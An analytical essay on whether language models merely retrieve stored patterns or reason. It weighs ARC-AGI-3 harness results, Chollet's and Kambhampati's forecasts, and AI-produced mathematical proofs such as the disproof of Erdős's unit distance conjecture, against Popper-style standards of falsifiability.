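In July 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 92.5%. The possible explanations are the same as for o3. Developers may have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, which Chollet would still call memorization, and they don't publish enough to rule this out. A defender of the retrieval view who uses this explanation must also claim that the training covered the rules of nearly all the hidden puzzles. One could test that claim by writing puzzles whose rules don't occur in any collection of similar puzzles and checking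 whether the score falls sharply.

### ARC-AGI-3 and two ways of keeping notes

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. ARC Prize first tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. Its paper reported a score of about 0.5% for the best leading model. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

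The September results for GPT-6 Astra depended on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations, so that earlier work remains available. ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much a model reasons before it acts.

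| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9% and described the benchmark as saturated. News coverage widely compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW had published the comparison too, but its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. The article also notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

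Nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the harness solved the games or told the model the rules. A person playing a game remembers earlier moves without having to choose which to write down, so the Provider Adapter result may be the better guide to whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The Standard result is better for ranking models from different companies, and it also measures how well a model takes notes. ARC Prize now reports both and says a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness.

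Before the launch, ARC Prize staff expected that AI would need many more actions than people to work out a game, even when it succeeded. They have since withdrawn that forecast. On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. In a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, the staff now write that once frontier AI "'understands' the mechanics," it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

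While playing, Astra also invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were and what it planned to do. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a program to find paths through a maze, added programs for fighting and for predicting guards' movements, and checked its predictions against what happened. Maze-solving programs are common on the web, so a defender of the stored-template reading can say that Astra retrieved each part. But it couldn't have retrieved the game's rules if the game was as new as ARC Prize intended. Combining the parts for such a game looks like the on-the-spot synthesis that Chollet said he wanted to see. However, the games have fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

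### Whether narrowing the claim was fair

After o3, Chollet held that a language model on its own only fetches programs, while a system that searches when given a problem can build new ones. He had drawn this distinction by June 2024, when he credited Jack Cole's retraining as adaptation and told Patel that broader generalization requires a deep search. He also publicly acknowledged o3's success the day it was announced. By Lakatos's standard, this is a respectable way to revise a theory.

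He gave no way to tell whether a system searches, and inferred that o3 does from its scores and cost. If success on new puzzles is the evidence that a model searches, then no result can contradict the claim that models without search fail on new puzzles. Earlier tests had the same problem with familiarity and stored templates.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* draws a more workable distinction between reasoning systems and base language models, which answer ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in one go without extended reasoning. Under this distinction, the narrowed view makes a testable prediction that base models will keep failing at new puzzles, however large they become, unless developers train them on very similar ones.

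Astra's 96.7% with no reasoning effort does not necessarily contradict this, because a game takes many moves and the model could work out the rules gradually from its notes or the record of earlier moves. A cleaner test would give a large model newly written ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and require the answer grid immediately. If the model solved most of them, Chollet's narrowed claim would also be false.

In the same post, Chollet named a weakness he expected in o3. Its programs were sentences, which can't be run to check whether they work, so a model has to judge them, and its judgement might fail on unfamiliar problems. o3's score of 3% on ARC-AGI-2 is consistent with this. The later score of 92.5% shows that the weakness, if it caused the low score, was not a lasting limit. Chollet had also predicted that intuition-guided search at test time would be a powerful way to handle arbitrary tasks, and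 results since then support him.

The revised claim is therefore still partly testable, but it covers much less. It doesn't cover models that write intermediate text before they answer, as most leading models now do. Kambhampati extended approximate retrieval to these reasoning models as a working hypothesis, whereas Chollet exempted at least o3 from it.

### Other dated forecasts

Chollet told Patel that there would be more software engineers in five years, a forecast that can be checked in June 2029. He connected it to his view of language models, arguing that if they could solve problems they had never seen, nobody would need software engineers. The forecast will be a poor test of that view, since cheaper software could increase the demand for engineers or a recession could reduce it.

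Chollet also forecast that a good ARC solver would search over programs made of discrete, logical operations, with neural networks suggesting where to look. Contest entrants have kept trying such searches. A program by Case and Danger, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It contains no neural network and costs a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle, so the score is impressive for the price. Combined with the leading 2025 contest entry, it reached 31.5%. Both scores are far below 92.5%. The design Chollet described in June 2024 differs from a reasoning model, although he can say that such a model's text is a program search in English. Astra came closest to his plan in the test that let it run code, but there the language model controlled the process and wrote search programs as it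 needed them.

In December 2024 François Chollet wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He didn't say when that would happen. A model first passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 after five years, on ARC-AGI-2 after about fourteen months, and on ARC-AGI-3 after six months, or longer if only results from the Standard harness count. ARC Prize is working on another version.

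| Claim | Who and when | Outcome | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models cannot assemble plans on their own | Kambhampati, 2023 | Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning problems, and 231 with random names | Redescribed as reasoning compiled into retrieval |
| A language model is unlikely to reach 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year | Chollet, June 2024 | o3-preview scored 87.5% in December 2024, after training on 300 ARC puzzles | Conceded for o3; claim narrowed to models without test-time search |
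| Adding deliberate reasoning to language models is the hard part | Chollet, June 2024 | o1-preview came out in September 2024 and o3-preview's results in December | Redescribed as a new architecture |
| A good ARC solver will be a discrete program search guided by neural networks | Chollet, June 2024 | Reasoning models took the lead | Redescribed as program search in English |
| ARC-AGI-2 may hold o3 below 30% | Chollet, December 2024 | About 3% in May 2025 | Correct |
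| AI will need more actions than people in ARC-AGI-3 games | ARC Prize, before March 2026 | With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer on 96% of levels | Conceded |
| There will be more software engineers in five years | Chollet, June 2024 | Due in June 2029 | Cannot be judged yet |
| Scaling up deep learning will not lead to AGI | Chollet, June 2024 | No date and no agreed test | Cannot be judged yet |

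## New mathematical results as a test of novelty

Nobody outside the companies could rule out that developers had trained their models on puzzles like those in ARC. An open problem in mathematics seems a cleaner test, because a model can't have stored a proof that nobody has written. If a model finds a correct proof, the stored-text reading is false for that answer. The stored-template reading may still hold, since the proof could consist of familiar methods rearranged. Its defenders would then have to say how much a model can rearrange templates if it only retrieves and blends them.

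### Ten solutions that were already in print

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the unsolved ones. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom corrected Weil. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published work he had missed.

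This was retrieval in the ordinary sense, and it was useful. If nobody had checked, it would have looked like strong evidence against the approximate retrieval view. Such a mistake is least likely with famous problems, because specialists would have noticed an earlier solution.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by choosing a longer distance in the grid as the unit. In a large grid with spacing 1, most points have 12 others at distance 5, because 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25. Shrinking the grid until that distance is 1 gives about 6n pairs.

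Some longer distances occur even more often. To find them, mathematicians treat the grid points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some primes can be factored in this system, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, so 65 is both 4² + 7² and 8² + 1². Each further prime of this kind doubles the choices but lengthens the distance, so the grid has to grow. The number of pairs therefore grows only as n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, and the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above a fixed value greater than 1. The best known upper bound, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3).

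OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture during tests on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. The proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above 0 and infinitely many n. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

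Nine mathematicians checked and simplified an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. According to Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, the model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the write-up with Codex, another OpenAI system.

### How the proof works

Erdős used more and more primes in the Gaussian integers, while the new proof keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system. A number field is made by adding solutions of a polynomial equation to the fractions, and its degree measures how much was added. The Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree 2. The simplified proof needs only one prime, such as 101. In a suitable field of degree 2f, 101 breaks into f pairs of factors, which gives f separate choices. Choosing k factors from each pair, with repeats allowed, gives (k + 1)^f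 combinations.

Not every combination corresponds to a number in the field. But the combinations fall into h classes, so at least one class contains at least (k + 1)^f / h of them. Comparing the combinations in that class gives at least that many numbers at distance exactly 1 from zero.

The points are numbers from the field that lie within fixed bounds. Adding one of the distance-1 numbers to a point usually gives another point, one unit away. If there are a^f points, each with b^f neighbours on average, then the number of pairs one unit apart is half of (ab)^f, which is roughly the number of points raised to the power 1 + log b / log a. If a were 1,000 and b were 2, the exponent would be about 1.1 however large f became. In Erdős's grid, the number of neighbours grows more slowly, so the exponent falls towards 1 as points are added.

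The argument works only if h grows slowly enough for (k + 1)^f to exceed it. The proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of fields of increasing degree that stay simple in a precise sense and in which 101 always splits completely. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had developed the theory that guarantees such sequences, which are called infinite class field towers.

### Old tools and a disputed kind of originality

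Alon and colleagues found precedents for nearly every part. Hendrik Lenstra had used class field towers to construct codes, and other mathematicians had used the towers to pack spheres. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had sorted combinations of primes into classes in much the same way for a different purpose. The new part was letting the degree of the field go to infinity in a problem about points in a plane.

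Sawin explains why people might not think of using ever larger fields. The natural generalization replaces the Gaussian integers with another fixed field and lets the points spread out, but it gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one picks, which is no reason to expect that ever larger fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree and failed. He had thought of raising the degree, but considered it a frightening approach that often doesn't work. The closest variations on the known construction therefore failed, which counts against describing the proof as a light adaptation of a stored template.

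The nine mathematicians gave different accounts of how original the proof was. Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom called the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalization of Erdős's. He thought people had missed it because the solver had to try to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with other number fields and know class field theory. Melanie Matchett Wood believed the right group of experts would have found a counterexample in the time they spent studying the model's, but nobody had a reason to assemble them.

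*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, later arrived at the central structure of the same proof after 15 rounds of exploration, each building on notes from earlier ones. Google released the model before OpenAI announced its proof, so the model probably hadn't seen the proof, although the people running the system knew that the conjecture was false. The rediscovery makes it less likely that the idea was in OpenAI's private training data. Both models may have blended the same published techniques, but they may also both have reasoned well, since mathematicians often make the same discovery independently.

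### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

A single success is weak evidence of how often a model fails. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures. Companies also often don't disclose costs or human help, and it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

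For Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems on his site that were still open in August 2026. He looked for problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had $300, 72 hours and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but no internet access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Writing in Lean adds a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the unit distance proof took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

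Epoch then spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, some with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more problems. One was a question Erdős dated to 1931, about sets of numbers in which no two selections have the same total. Both 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 have this property, but the second set has a smaller largest number. Erdős thought that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved this.

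| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |

If Astra had retrieved a stored outline for problem 74, it would probably have used the same outline each time. Its three different arguments are mild evidence that it constructed them, although a model could also have stored several suitable methods. Adamczewski and Bloom say their count is based on a superficial first look. The 63 failures are poor evidence for retrieval, because human mathematicians had failed to solve any of the 68 problems.

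The set is already a less demanding test of new models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the problems as solved by 29 October, many by a single OpenAI release.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model, that covered 372 results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, which makes the success rate about 9%. OpenAI claimed to have solved 63% of the 372 problems completely and special cases of another 27%. It included prompts and summaries of the model's attempts with only ten of the proofs.

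OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but some to contain serious errors.

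Someone also needs to check that a Lean proof proves the intended statement. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge led a study of OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the study found the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

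With these reservations, the release weakens one way of playing down the unit distance result. Timothy Gowers had been relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. But Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, and that kind of luck can't explain the others if their proofs hold up.

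### Mossel's four requirements

In January, four months before OpenAI announced the unit distance proof, Mossel (2026) argued in *The Refutability Gap* that claims about language models reasoning or discovering new science fail Popper's test of falsifiability. Critics usually make this charge against sceptics. Mossel points out that outsiders can't search the training data to see whether a finding is new, and can't repeat the experiment because companies keep updating their models. They would also need the transcript to tell how much the scientists contributed through their prompts, and a record of failed attempts to tell how selective the reports are.

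He asks developers to publish

- the algorithm that trained the model,
- the training data, with an effective tool for searching it,
- the model itself, and
- the full transcript of the interaction with it.

OpenAI's unit distance result doesn't fully meet any of these requirements. The model was internal, and Quanta Magazine points out that the published chain of thought is a summary that two experts rewrote with Codex. The requirements also don't explicitly include reporting failed attempts on other problems, although Mossel lists leaving them out as a pitfall. Epoch reported its failures, but the models it tested have secret training data. Testing an open model on problems like Epoch's could make both the failures and the training data public.

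Mossel's use of Popper is somewhat loose. Popper's criterion applies to statements, and a company's secrecy makes a statement hard to test but not unfalsifiable in principle. Anyone who finds an error in a proof can refute the claim that it is correct, as the withdrawn manuscripts show. But outsiders can't check whether the model worked the proof out or found its main ideas in its training data.

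The same secrecy protects the approximate retrieval view from refutation, because people who can't search the training data can't show that the decisive idea was missing from it. The Navier–Stokes result has already led to such a dispute. According to Infobae, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Full transcripts and searchable data could do much to settle the dispute. They would be less decisive about templates, which word searches easily miss, and Mossel himself notes that a result may appear in the data in another language or formulation.

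### What the recombination reply would have to forbid

Defenders of the view can always reply that a new proof recombines stored techniques, and this description is often accurate. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had settled whether every group, a basic structure in algebra, has a property called soficity. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies groups at Cambridge, found the result less novel than it had first appeared, while Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called it creative.

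Human mathematicians also recombine techniques, and people don't usually say Lenstra was just retrieving when he applied class field towers to coding theory. Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often synthesize existing ideas, and describe a spectrum from reproducing a known solution to recombining known techniques in legitimate research. Someone who calls that whole spectrum retrieval has switched to the any-learning reading, which also applies to people.

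Chollet can't easily dismiss a new result as a recombination of existing pieces, because he holds that a language model alone can't assemble existing pieces into a new program. A successful recombination therefore counts against his original claim, but not against the narrower version, which exempts models that search before answering.

The reply fits Kambhampati's view better, because he suspects that reasoning models combine plausible steps that a checker can verify. But a correct proof establishes its theorem from first principles, which is his test for reasoning. He could still ask for assurance that the model's next proof will be correct, but mathematicians can't give that assurance about their own proofs either.

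The reply rules out no result unless someone states, before the results come in, how far recombination can reach. Naming the stored techniques isn't enough, because a mathematician who had never heard of class field towers would probably have missed the unit distance proof as well. A better starting point is Gowers's proposal to measure a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints amount to k bits, an expert without them could try all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits means 1,024 attempts, which a machine can manage, while forty bits means about a trillion.

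Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs only a few hints, perhaps to look for a counterexample, to generalize Erdős's grid, and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He suspects that the proof by which Larry Guth and Nets Katz nearly solved a related Erdős problem would need many more. A defender of the approximate retrieval view could therefore predict that models will solve problems that need few hints and fail on those that need many. Gowers himself bets that AI will soon solve many problems that are hard to explain away as easier than expected.

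A proof looks easier once one has read it, so a defender could always shorten the hints afterwards. First Proof is a project that gives AI systems problems its contributors have solved but not published. In its second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. The contributors could prevent such revisions by writing out the hints for their own proofs before any model tried the problems. If success didn't fall as the hints grew longer, the limit on recombination would be false.

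Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that in November a committee of physicists accepted OpenAI's Lean proof that the theory is mathematically sound. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. A second part of the problem, the mass gap, remains open. Edward Witten, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, thinks a solution is far off because nobody has left comparable work to build on. A defender of the approximate retrieval view could adopt his guess as a prediction and agree in advance that an AI proof of the mass gap would count against the view.
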